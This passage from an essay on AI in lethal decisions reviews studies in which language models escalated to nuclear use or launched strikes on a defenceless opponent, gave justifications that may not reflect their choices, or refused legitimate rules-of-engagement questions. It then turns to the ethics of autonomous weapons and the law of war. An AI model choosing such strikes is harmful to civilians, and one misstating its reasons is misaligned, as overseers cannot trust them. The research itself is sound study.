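In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to choose a course of action in 136 scenarios that were based on real conflicts since 1945 and included problems such as human shields. The leading commercial models mostly stayed within the law. Small models of the kind that could run on equipment in the field had violation rates approaching 70%. A drone that has lost its data link may have to rely on a small model, so results from the largest models could be falsely reassuring.

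### Newer models in nuclear crises

Most tests of newer models involve nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and then simultaneously chose an action, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

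In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but only because the simulation sometimes randomly escalated a model's choice to imitate accidents.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the situation. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

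The rules of the game also favored escalation. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A leader who made concessions would usually have lost territory, so the models' choices reflect the scoring as much as their attitude to nuclear weapons.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* removes that incentive by asking eight models, including GPT-5.2, single questions with no points for winning. In its 76 escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers and to threaten their use in 8% to 22%. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, which gave models more chances to use a weapon, but this explains only part of the difference. A 2% chance on each turn would lead to nuclear use in about 28% of games, whereas GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons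 in 64%.

A third experiment suggests the opposite. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians and told the models that their leaders expected to win. In one version, a launch was the only way to win. In another, it would make victory certain. In a third, the country was already well ahead and did not need to launch. Touchent ran each version 30 times in several languages.

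| Launch rate, English / Japanese | Losing | Level | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

GPT-5.2's willingness to use nuclear weapons varied widely across all three experiments. It almost never chose nuclear use when answering single questions, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games and launched in nearly every one of Touchent's runs.

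### Are the models weighing costs and benefits?

Many of the published justifications sound like the planner's calculation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained a launch it made when it was already winning: "The marginal cost of launching is zero, and it eliminates all residual risk." By the efficiency threshold, this is correct if the victims' deaths are given no weight. GPT-5.2 launched every time in English, whether or not it needed to, as would a planner that gave those deaths no weight.

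A text can discuss costs and benefits even if no calculation produced it. One way to check is to test whether the choice changes when the stakes change and stays the same when only an irrelevant detail changes.

Some models pass the first half of this test. In English, Claude Sonnet launched less often as a launch became less useful, and Claude Opus launched only when it was losing. But Claude Haiku launched more often when the sides were level than when it was losing.

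Switching the prompt to Japanese cut Sonnet's launch rate from 93% to 17% when the sides were level, although the facts were the same. In Japanese, Sonnet wrote that there was "no reason to pay the moral cost", a cost that the prompt never mentions. Translation errors don't explain the effect, which also appeared when Touchent kept the prompt in English and changed only the language in which Sonnet had to reason. In that follow-up, which used the version where the country was already winning, the launch rate was 93% with reasoning in English and 37% in Japanese, so if Sonnet's choices come from a calculation, the value it put on a life depended on the language it reasoned in.

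Models sometimes reject the calculation altogether in their justifications. Claude Opus, losing and reasoning in Japanese, wrote that a nation that chooses genocide to win "is not qualified for victory". Opus still launched in 43% of its runs in that situation, even though this statement reads like a constraint.

Repeating a question can also change the answer. In the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, models answered each escalation prompt five times, with only the order of the options changed. They gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A planner with fixed weights would switch like this only if two options were almost tied.

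It is also unclear whether the models' written reasons cause their choices. In Touchent's English runs where the country was already winning, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning used moral words and in 11 of the other 17. The model produces its reasons and its decision together, so Touchent does not claim that one causes the other. Payne made the models write their assessments before choosing, which rules out justifications invented afterward but doesn't prove that the assessments determined the choices. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often described its position as worsening but still held back.

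Asking models to reason more does not reliably solve the problem. Li and colleagues found that models broke the law less often when they wrote out their reasoning first. But when Sonnet was already winning, its launch rate rose from 40% under the ordinary English prompt to 93% when Touchent told it to write all its analysis in English. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues, in which better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices.

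*HarvestBench* (2026) measures the effect of wording more directly, though with animals instead of people. Nine models made 7,201 decisions about whether a vehicle should accept a loss, such as using extra fuel, to avoid running over an animal. When the researchers removed the prompt's references to moral behavior, the models almost always ran the animals over. When they kept those references but added four points about driving mechanics after them, the kill rate of the middle-ranked models rose by 15 to 35 percentage points.

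The experiments suggest that the better models respond to stakes, so the reasons they give have some connection to their choices. But the weights they give to different considerations are unstable, so an officer who estimated one by experiment could not rely on the estimate once the prompt changed.

### From simulations to real use

Presenting the decision as a game may make models more likely to escalate. Touchent presented it as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Drinkall cites a hypothesis that abstract computer war games encourage human players to escalate because the games hide the moral consequences. Drinkall instructed the models to treat their decisions as having real consequences for human lives, but civilian strikes still occurred.

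In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4o controlled a simulated creature that was running out of energy and could attack another to take its supply. It attacked in 83.3% of trials under the ordinary prompt and in 16.7% when the prompt called the task a game. This suggests that calling a task a game does not always make a model more violent, but the evidence is weak because the published averages fit a sample of just six trials per prompt.

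The list of available actions also affects what models choose. Half of Drinkall's options were strikes, and Drinkall accepts that this may have encouraged aggression. The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark tested its own list by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. In those answers, they mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, for example by proposing diplomacy while holding force in reserve. A list of single actions therefore leaves out some moderate plans, though most of the models' alternatives were close to a listed option.

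A deployed system would also differ from the public models in these tests. Developers may retrain it on military material, connect it to intelligence reports and give it different instructions. Drinkall thinks the tendencies could plausibly survive retraining because they are hard to remove. Retraining could also make a model more willing to use force. Johns and colleagues counted every refusal as a failure, and found that words such as "engage" made some models refuse legitimate questions about the rules. A military customer would want fewer of these refusals, but removing them might also remove some useful refusals.

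Newer versions have replaced all the models that Drinkall and Payne tested, so the exact rates they measured are weak evidence about current systems. The experiments also cannot show whether models are worse than officers, because neither Drinkall nor the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark gave people the same choices. Drinkall's casualty value of 27.7 is not meaningfully comparable to a real cut-off value, because it averages over types of target and does not estimate the deaths from any particular strike.

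The most useful result for designers is probably that models which know the rule against attacking civilians will sometimes pick such an attack from a clearly labeled list of options. Deleting five options would solve this in Drinkall's simulation, but a planning assistant that writes its proposals in ordinary sentences has no such list, and the buildings it proposes to strike may not be labeled.

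## What is the case for letting machines do the weighing?

Defenders of autonomous weapons think machines can decide on lethal force better than people, or will one day be able to, because soldiers in combat often judge badly. They add that commanders already weigh civilian lives against military aims, and that software could do so more openly and with fewer deaths.

### A guard with nothing to lose

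The best-known version of the argument is in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) by Arkin, who built the ethical governor. He expects robots to become more humane than soldiers, though not perfect. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure of its target, and a commander can sacrifice it. It does not act from anger or revenge, and it can combine data from many sensors faster than a person can. It also need not fit new information to an existing belief, as people under stress tend to do. That tendency may have contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

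The formula for the depot sentry gives an idea of how much fear could matter. Suppose a guard stands alone at a checkpoint, an attacker would kill only the guard, and the guard's life counts the same as an innocent stranger's. If the only choices are to shoot or wait, shooting has the higher expected utility once the guard is more than 50% sure that the stranger is an attacker. If a robot worth a tenth as much as a life takes the guard's place, that threshold rises to 91%. At 60% certainty, the guard would shoot but the robot would wait, so the stranger could approach and explain.

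The gain almost disappears if the robot is protecting other people. With ten soldiers asleep behind the checkpoint, the threshold is about 8% for the human guard and 9% for the robot, because the robot's shot still protects the ten soldiers. Robots would therefore help civilians much more when they replace soldiers than when they defend them.

In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), the philosopher Erich Riesen also argues that just war theory requires armies to use non-lethal weapons when these would achieve the objective without needless risk to their own soldiers. Human troops can rarely meet that condition, he says, but robots often could. He cites the engineer John Canning's idea of a "dream machine" that targets weapons instead of people, so that a civilian carrying a gun for protection would lose only the gun. Riesen also wants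 to spare soldiers trauma and guilt, and to shift the blame for mistakes to the companies, governments and international bodies that build the weapons and set the rules.

### What soldiers reported in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence about how people behave in war is a US Army survey in Iraq, which 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines answered anonymously between late August and early October 2006. About 10% reported mistreating non-combatants, which meant hitting or kicking them or damaging property without need. More than a third thought torture was acceptable to save a comrade's life or obtain important information, and 17% agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants.

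| Answers in the 2006 survey, as Arkin gives them | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for destroying private property without need | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation and not known how to respond | 28% | 31% |

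These answers are disturbing, but they cover attitudes and lesser abuses, not how many civilians the troops wrongly killed. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that under good leadership, people who have a bad thought do not act on it.

Human soldiers' conduct can also improve. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, studied a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq whose leaders gave them a 60-to-90-minute session built around clips from war films. Before the training, 13.6% of 397 soldiers reported damaging property unnecessarily. Three months afterward, 5.0% of 421 soldiers did. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

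There was no untrained group for comparison, and the training may have taught soldiers which answers their commanders wanted. Even so, a robot that outperformed the soldiers of 2006 might not outperform trained soldiers. The human baseline is also uncertain. Warner and colleagues report that 44% of soldiers in the 2006 survey would have reported a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, while Arkin's figure implies 55%.

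Anger and fear do not explain every civilian death. The Israeli officers who accepted up to 20 civilian deaths per strike were following an order, and an obedient robot would have followed it too. In *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, Arkin would give robots the right to refuse unethical orders, but whoever writes a robot's rules decides which orders count as unethical. Arkin also cites a much-disputed 1947 study that reported that only 15% of American infantrymen had fired at enemy positions during an engagement. If many soldiers are reluctant to kill, replacing them with robots removes that restraint as well as the anger.

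### Weights that people can read

A person who approves strikes already has to weigh lives. Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* lists the questions a human in the loop must answer, including how many civilian casualties to expect and whether they are proportionate to the military advantage. That person may never state how much weight they gave each life. If a machine's planning software uses a written weight, lawyers and critics can read it before anyone fires, argue that it is too low, and have it changed in every machine at once.

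Records could also help after an attack. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) argues that an audit trail "provides the evidence required to hold [commanders] to account". *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (Müller, 2016) argues that recording may also prevent some wrongful killings, as it seems to do when police officers film their own actions.

Someone still has to choose the weights. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, propose that public authorities set a "tolerance level", which specifies how reliably a weapon must attack only combatants. They compare it to the loads and floods that a bridge must withstand. A level might permit attacks on one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. Engineers would be responsible for building the weapon to that standard, and commanders for using it only in the conditions it was designed for.

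Public control of this kind may be hard to get. The Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* criticizes ASIMOV, a US government program to measure the "ethical difficulty" of uses of autonomy, for trying to score whether a given number of civilian deaths is worth it. The article quotes the program's stated aim of creating benchmarks, which does not by itself assign a value to a life. But the benchmarks are meant to reflect "military operational values", so the military would supply the standard for judging its own weapons.

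The argument from explicit weights is sound for a planner whose weights are written down and that outsiders can inspect. It does not apply to a language model, which contains no such number. Gaza shows the danger of secrecy, since the limit of 20 deaths was explicit from the first day of the war but the public learned of it from journalists months later. Sharing a number also spreads mistakes, because a hundred machines with the same wrong weight will all err the same way, whereas a hundred officers' errors will vary.

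### The cost of refusing

If a machine would kill fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaces, a government that refuses to use it chooses the outcome with more deaths. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin says there may then be a "moral imperative" to use it, and compares this to Human Rights Watch's position on using precision-guided bombs in cities. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, the retired US Air Force general Deptula warns that most proposed restrictions would probably put more lives at risk.

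*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* counts the people an army defends among the possible victims. Asking Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea to give up a major military advantage means asking their citizens to accept more danger, so advocates of a ban owe them a strong reason. The article accepts that supporters of autonomous weapons have to prove that each weapon can comply with the law of war.

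*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) uses an example to show how using an autonomous weapon could become a duty. An enemy command center in a city has five to ten civilians inside, mostly cleaners and secretaries, and destroying it would justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building and might damage the offices next door. A small armed drone would recognize uniforms and kill the soldiers, but it would probably also shoot three to five civilians because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. Since the law requires attackers to minimize civilian harm, choosing the bomb would be illegal.

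One objection is that the drone aims at the civilians it kills, which the principle of distinction forbids, whereas the bomb kills them incidentally. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that the drone is not an agent. The attacker directs both weapons at the command center and foresees civilian deaths either way, and a bomb cannot tell a cleaner from a soldier at all. This reply seems strong when the alternative is the bomb, because the bomb would have killed the drone's victims anyway. It is weaker when the alternative is the same drone with a remote pilot, who might see the mop and recognize a cleaner.

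Simpson and Müller do not think saving lives overall is enough to justify a policy. Suppose each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another nearly removes the risk for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million, leaving 11 expected deaths. They find the second policy objectionable, although it saves more lives, because it endangers some people to benefit others.

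Autonomous weapons pass Simpson and Müller's test only if enemy civilians are safer than they would be facing an all-human force, and if the remaining risk is as low as technology allows. It does not matter that the attacking side's soldiers gain even more safety than those civilians. Simpson and Müller call it "a deep and difficult question" whether real weapons would pass. Other opponents would reject the test itself. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) argues against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules better than people do.

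### Which human?

In a 2023 article, the legal scholar Heller accused opponents of autonomous weapons of comparing machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and is immune to fear and anger. Real soldiers have biases and get tired, and Heller thinks machines will eventually follow the law better than human soldiers do. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies to criticisms of that article, including *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025).

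Defenders of autonomous weapons can choose a human comparison that favors their case too. Arkin compares the machines with soldiers under the stress of combat. Riesen sets what is probably a harder standard, asking that a weapon match the average performance of systems with a human in the loop, such as today's drones. A drone pilot is already out of danger and can see through the same sensors, so two of the advantages Arkin claims for autonomous weapons apply to any unmanned vehicle. Riesen accepts this for the argument about non-lethal weapons. Autonomy adds speed, freedom from fatigue and the ability to work without a data link. Arkin would also point out that distance can numb a pilot to killing.

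### From trials to war

*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* calls for tests that realistically reproduce how and where an army will use each weapon. It predicts that many designs, especially those based on machine learning, will fail these tests, and that manufacturers and militaries may then press for easier ones. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that a weapon's reliability cannot be assessed without considering who uses it and in what setting.

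The depot's cameras correctly identified nine in ten attackers and nine in ten bystanders. In a trial where half the people are attackers, 90% of those labeled "attacker" are attackers. On a road where only one person in a hundred is an attacker, that figure falls to about 8%, even though the cameras are just as accurate. A planner can correct for this given the true proportion of attackers, but in war that number is usually a guess, and the enemy will also try to look harmless.

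Trial results should carry over best to places with few civilians. The main example in *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* is an unmanned fighter that attacks only aircraft inside airspace closed to civilian traffic. Such a weapon could well be lawful, but it would save few civilians because hardly any are there. Arkin's argument has a similar gap. His survey comes from a counterinsurgency, where soldiers lived among civilians and could not easily identify the enemy, yet he proposes ethical robots for narrow tasks in wars between states.

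### More strikes, more deaths

Even a weapon that performs as promised could increase the number of civilians killed. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes that kill four civilians each, or 400 in all. Autonomous weapons halve the deaths per strike to two, but they also make strikes cheaper, so the army carries out 300. It now kills 600 civilians, 50% more. Total deaths would fall only if the army carried out fewer than 200 strikes.

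This can happen without anyone becoming more careless. Suppose a commander accepts one expected civilian death for every 10 points of military value. A strike expected to kill four civilians needs a target worth 40, but one expected to kill two needs a target worth only 20. If three times as many targets meet the lower threshold, the number of strikes can triple while each remains proportionate by the commander's own standard, because that standard applies to each strike separately and not to the total.

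More strikes might reduce total deaths by shortening the war or replacing artillery fire that would have killed more people. A fair comparison would cover the whole campaign, including the attacks that the new strikes replaced, and account for where the new strikes fall. If the army begins to hit villages it had left alone, the people there are in more danger even if total deaths fall, and the weapons fail Simpson and Müller's test.

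Cheaper and safer attacks could also make wars more frequent, an objection Arkin lists. Riesen answers that this objection applies to every technology that makes fighting safer, and that the size of the effect is an empirical question. Müller expects wars to become more likely in the short run but not in the long run, and thinks the reduction in suffering will probably outweigh this. But Müller says the consequences would "certainly be bad" if the weapons became cheap and easy to obtain, yet Arkin and *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* list low cost among the weapons' advantages.

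Neither Müller nor Riesen gives figures for these effects, and Arkin's laboratory tested its prototype only in simulation. A proper test of the argument would compare strikes and civilian deaths for similar forces with and without autonomous weapons, using counts that do not come from the attacker alone. The evidence from Gaza is only indirect. Lavender suggests how far software can increase the number of targets, but people still approved the strikes, and the army loosened its limits on civilian deaths at the same time, so it is hard to separate the effect of the software from that of the looser limits.

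## What moral limits on killing does a cost-benefit sum leave out?

Comparisons between machines and soldiers usually measure success by how many innocent people die. Many moral philosophers think that even an accurate count of deaths leaves out part of what makes killing wrong. Their objections apply to any cost-benefit sum about killing, whether an officer or a computer calculates it. In the first version of the sentry's sum, an attacker's death counted as zero and a bystander's death counted as a loss of *W*. These philosophers object to both values. They think an attacker's life still matters, and they deny that an army may take an innocent life whenever the gain exceeds some ordinary amount.

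### Rights as limits on action

Adding rights to the score would not be enough to make a system respect them, as Nozick (1974) explains in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Suppose a mob enraged by a crime is about to burn part of a town, and officials can calm it by punishing a man they know to be innocent. If their goal is to minimize the total number of rights violations, they should punish him, because the mob would violate many more rights. Nozick calls this approach a "utilitarianism of rights".

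He instead treats rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. Someone who accepts these constraints rules out every action that violates a right, then chooses the best remaining action. Suppose a saboteur hidden in the dark is about to kill ten sleeping soldiers, and would run away if the sentry shot the farmer. A planner that minimized rights violations would shoot the farmer, but one with a side constraint would not, even though ten people would die.

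Nozick's reason is that people live separate lives. Someone who endures a painful hour at the dentist benefits from it later. If the army kills the farmer to save ten soldiers, the soldiers benefit and the farmer gets nothing, and there is no larger social being that benefits overall.

A very high *W* would not satisfy Nozick. He imagines that you borrow a tool on the condition that you use it in a certain way only if the gain is above a set amount. It is still a tool despite the condition. Similarly, a planner with a high *W* treats the farmer's life as something the army may use when enough is at stake. Nozick also considers giving one's own violations an infinite negative weight, but dismisses this as "gimmicky". Such a weight would stop the sentry from ever firing, as would a strict ranking that puts innocent lives first.

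Side constraints are a coherent alternative to the score, but Nozick's argument from separate lives does not show that everyone must accept them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* points out that a utilitarian can hold that it is rational to reduce suffering whoever bears it, without believing in a social being. On this view, the dentist's patient is just a case involving one person. Even if the soldiers' gain cannot make up for the farmer's loss, Nozick needs a further argument to show that nobody may impose that loss, and the one he gives is suggestive but not compelling, according to the encyclopedia.

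### Aiming force at the right person

In *War and Massacre*, written during the Vietnam War, Nagel (1972) contrasts utilitarians, who care most about what will happen, with absolutists, who care most about what they are doing to people. Absolutists still weigh consequences, but only among actions that don't involve murder, which Nagel defines as deliberately killing the harmless. He thinks people who plan a massacre go wrong as soon as they treat it as an option, before they compare its benefits with its costs. This is an argument for removing such actions from a planning system's options instead of penalizing them.

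Nagel's central principle is that something about a person must justify any hostile treatment of that person. This permits firing at a soldier who is throwing grenades at you, but not machine-gunning his wife and children nearby to distract him, even if that would let you capture him alive. Nagel tentatively suggests testing a justification by whether you could offer it to the victim. A soldier can tell the enemy he is bayoneting, "It's either you or me." Nobody could have said anything like that to the people of Hiroshima, whom the United States killed to push their government into surrendering.

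The officers at the depot could tell a dying saboteur that they shot him because he was carrying explosives toward sleeping soldiers, but they could tell the farmer only that they weren't sure who he was and that the ammunition was valuable. Doubling the ammunition would change the result of the sum but nothing about the farmer. Nagel admits that a utilitarian would offer the farmer exactly this explanation and expect a reasonable person to accept it, so his test clarifies the disagreement without settling it.

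The same principle limits what soldiers may do to an enemy. Nagel condemns weapons that maim or disfigure more than is needed to stop a soldier, because the conflict is with the threat the soldier poses, not with his existence as a human being. An attacker's suffering and death must therefore count as harms in a cost-benefit sum.

### Who is liable to be killed?

Nagel uses "innocent" to mean "currently harmless". So for him, a conscript who deeply regrets driving a tank toward you is a legitimate target, and a hairdresser who supports an evil government is not. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) asks instead who is responsible for the danger. He calls a person liable to be killed if their actions mean that killing them would neither wrong them nor violate their rights. Unlike deserving to die, being liable is not a reason to kill someone when nobody is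 in danger.

McMahan compares three accounts of what makes someone liable. On the first, which he credits to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, people are liable if, unless stopped, they will violate someone's right not to be killed, even through no fault of their own. On the culpability account, people are liable only if they are to blame for a threat. McMahan prefers a responsibility account, on which people are liable if they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm and their action had no objective justification.

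He illustrates responsibility without blame with a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. The driver is liable because he chose an activity that he knew carried a small risk to others. By contrast, a man is not liable if a villain has secretly rigged his phone to set off a bomb, because making a call is not a risky activity. Applied to the depot, the accounts give these answers:

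| Person approaching the depot | Rights account (Thomson) | Culpability account | Responsibility account (McMahan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unjustified saboteur who knows what he is doing | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| A careful driver whose truck has lost its brakes | Liable | Not liable | Liable |
| A courier who has no idea that his parcel contains a bomb | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| A farmer who poses no danger | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |

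The farmer is not liable to be killed under any of these accounts, however much ammunition is at stake. The accounts disagree about people who are dangerous without being at fault. Cameras would rarely show the difference between the saboteur and the courier.

McMahan also thinks that liability comes in degrees, which determine how severe a harm someone may suffer without being wronged. If the pedestrian could save herself in a way that left both her and the careful driver with minor injuries, she might have to do that instead of killing him. In the sentry's sum, this is a reason to give the attacker's death a higher cost, *A*, when the attacker is less responsible. Raising *A* can change the decision, because in the earlier sums the planner always chose a warning over a shot once *A* was above about 33.3. But McMahan's degrees set an upper limit on the harm, which a cost can only approximate.

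On McMahan's account, a justified attacker is not liable to be killed. If the depot belongs to an army waging an unjust war, a saboteur may be justified in blowing it up, and the guards would then wrong him by killing him. No planner could determine this from sensor data, and no army is likely to program its sentries to assume that its own cause is unjust. The law of war avoids the problem by giving soldiers on both sides the same rights.

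In *Justification and Liability in War*, McMahan responds to Uwe Steinhoff's objection that soldiers fighting a just war also endanger innocent people, and so they too become liable by McMahan's standard. McMahan's 2005 article contains a possible answer, in which a pilot in a just war is about to bomb a military facility, knowing that the blast will kill civilians just across the border in a neutral country. The pilot is not liable because the bombing is justified. The civilians are not liable either, so the pilot would wrong them, and they may shoot the plane down in self-defense.

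In the score, the expected harm *H* to the families across the road from the depot matters only until a larger benefit outweighs it. McMahan thinks a justified attack can still wrong the people it harms, so they still have a complaint against the attacker and sometimes a right to fight back.

### The least harmful adequate means

Even if someone is liable to be killed, killing them is wrong if it is unnecessary. Moral necessity is the duty to use the least harmful means that will adequately protect the people in danger. Choosing the option with the highest score can violate this duty, because a more harmful option can score higher if it brings other savings.

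Suppose the sentry is certain that the person at the fence is an attacker. It can shoot, at a cost of 1, or fire a net that stops attackers just as reliably without killing them. The net costs 3 because someone has to repack it. If *A* is zero, the planner shoots to save 2 units of work. If *A* is 5, it uses the net, but it goes back to shooting if the cost of repacking rises above 6. The duty of necessity requires the sentry to use the net in all of these cases, unless repacking it leaves someone in danger.

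To program this duty, designers have to decide how effective a less harmful option must be to count as adequate. Suppose a shot stops all attackers, the net stops 95%, and a warning stops 80%. If the option must be as effective as a shot, the sentry may shoot. If 90% is good enough, it must use the net. If 80% is good enough, it need only play the warning. Lowering the threshold spares attackers but puts the soldiers asleep beside the ammunition in more danger. Necessity therefore still involves a trade-off between lives, but it excludes convenience and expense.

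A planner needs to check liability as well as necessity, because killing an innocent person can sometimes be the only way to prevent a harm. A planner that checked only for less harmful means might still select the farmer as a target.

### Harm that is foreseen but not intended

None of this explains why soldiers may fire when they expect to kill people who are not liable, such as the families across the road. The usual answer is the doctrine of double effect, which dates back to Thomas Aquinas and which Bringsjord and colleagues tried to program. It allows an attacker to cause harm as an unintended side effect of a good action if the good outweighs the harm, but not as an aim or a means.

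The standard illustration of the doctrine of double effect involves two bombers. One kills a hundred civilians to terrorize their government into surrendering. The other destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill a hundred civilian workers. The doctrine forbids the first bombing because the deaths are the means to surrender. It can permit the second if the factory is important enough, because destroying the factory would help the war effort even if no one were inside.

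Philosophers have long doubted that the line between means and side effects is clear. Nagel describes planes bombing a village of a hundred people, about twenty of whom are guerrillas. Killing everyone looks like the means of killing the guerrillas, but the pilots could say that the means was bombing the guerrillas' area and that the other deaths were a side effect. Nagel prefers the plainer difference between what we do to people and what happens to them as a result of what we do, and he thinks that bombing the village is clearly something done to the villagers.

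In *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War*, Trumbull (2023) goes further and argues that the doctrine of double effect cannot justify any foreseen harm to innocent people. Trumbull imagines two pilots ordered to bomb the same factory, which is next to a school. One dreads killing the children, and the other is secretly pleased because he sees them as future soldiers. It would be strange to call the same mission permissible for one pilot and forbidden for the other. Trumbull concludes that the pilots' intentions help us judge their characters, but that facts about the victims determine whether they may drop the bombs.

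A defender can restate the doctrine without mentioning intentions, by saying that only the terror bomber uses civilians for his own purposes. Trumbull replies that people have a right not to be used but a stronger right not to be killed, and the factory workers are killed either way. This is the best part of his argument, because it shifts attention from the attacker's intentions to the victim's rights.

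Trumbull concludes that civilians who share responsibility for an unjust threat may suffer harm in proportion to their responsibility, but that attackers may not knowingly kill innocent civilians, even when the law allows it. If the officers at the depot expected a bullet to kill a child across the road, they would have to let the saboteur through. Trumbull still wants to keep the legal rule of proportionality because he fears that if the law forbade all incidental harm, states would widen the group of people they may target directly.

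Trumbull's position is in tension with the common view that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, killing someone innocent. He acknowledges this and cites Thomson's explanation that the bystander only redirects an existing threat. He also treats harm as either foreseen or unforeseen, but a shot fired near houses carries only a chance of hitting someone. This again raises Huemer's problem of how much risk an absolute rule allows. Trumbull weakens the case for double effect but doesn't offer a rule that armies could easily follow.

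The philosopher Michael Walzer proposed a revised version that would change the sentry's behavior less. Under it, soldiers must actively try to reduce foreseeable harm to civilians and accept some risk to themselves in doing so. A guard at the depot might have to move the gun so that it points away from the houses, even if that gives a poorer shot.

### The hijacked airliner

Germany's highest court had to decide whether the state may kill innocent people to save a larger number. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, and a 2003 incident in which an armed man circled over Frankfurt in a stolen light aircraft, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act. From January 2005, the act let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft if they had to assume that someone would use it to kill people and no other means would avert the danger. Pilots first had to try to warn and reroute the aircraft, then force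 it away, make it land or fire warning shots. Only the defense minister or a deputy could order it shot down.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck down the law that allowed the German air force to shoot down hijacked planes. Suppose a hijacked plane carries 200 passengers and has a 90% chance of crashing into a stadium, killing everyone aboard and 1,000 people below. Letting it fly on would lead to 1,080 expected deaths, while shooting it down would kill 200. Under the ruling, the state still may not shoot it down. The court reasoned that the passengers cannot control or escape their situation, and that killing them "as a means to save others" would treat them as "mere objects" and violate their human dignity, which the German constitution protects absolutely.

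The judges rejected several arguments against this conclusion. They called it a "preposterous fiction" that people who board a plane consent to being shot down. They refused to regard passengers as part of the weapon. They also rejected the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway, because a person's dignity doesn't depend on how long they have left to live, and officials would rarely know for certain that nobody could be saved. The duty to protect people on the ground made no difference, because the state may carry out that duty only by constitutional means.

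A defender of double effect could object that the passengers' deaths are not the means of saving the people in the stadium, since shooting down an empty plane would save them just as well. This objection does not affect the argument that each passenger has a claim to protection that the state cannot cancel by counting lives.

The court reached a different conclusion about planes that carry only attackers. The state may shoot down such a plane, because holding people responsible for what they have freely chosen to do respects them as persons. It may do so only if no less harmful option would work as well, and it must take account of people whom the debris could hit. The judges added that if someone alone in a suspicious plane ignores the air force's warnings, he is responsible for any remaining doubt, because he could easily have shown that he was harmless by turning away or landing.

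For the depot sentry, this reasoning suggests that a person who ignores a warning may bear some responsibility for the guards' doubt, but only if he heard the warning, understood it and had time to obey. A farmer who is deaf or speaks another language has had no chance to obey.

The ruling concerned the use of the armed forces outside a state of war, so it does not settle what soldiers may do in combat. The judges left open whether citizens might have to sacrifice their lives to defend against an attack aimed at destroying the state. They also did not decide whether a minister or pilot who shot down an airliner anyway would be guilty of a crime. The law also failed because the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in this kind of emergency, so even the part about planes carrying only attackers was void.

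### Killing under risk

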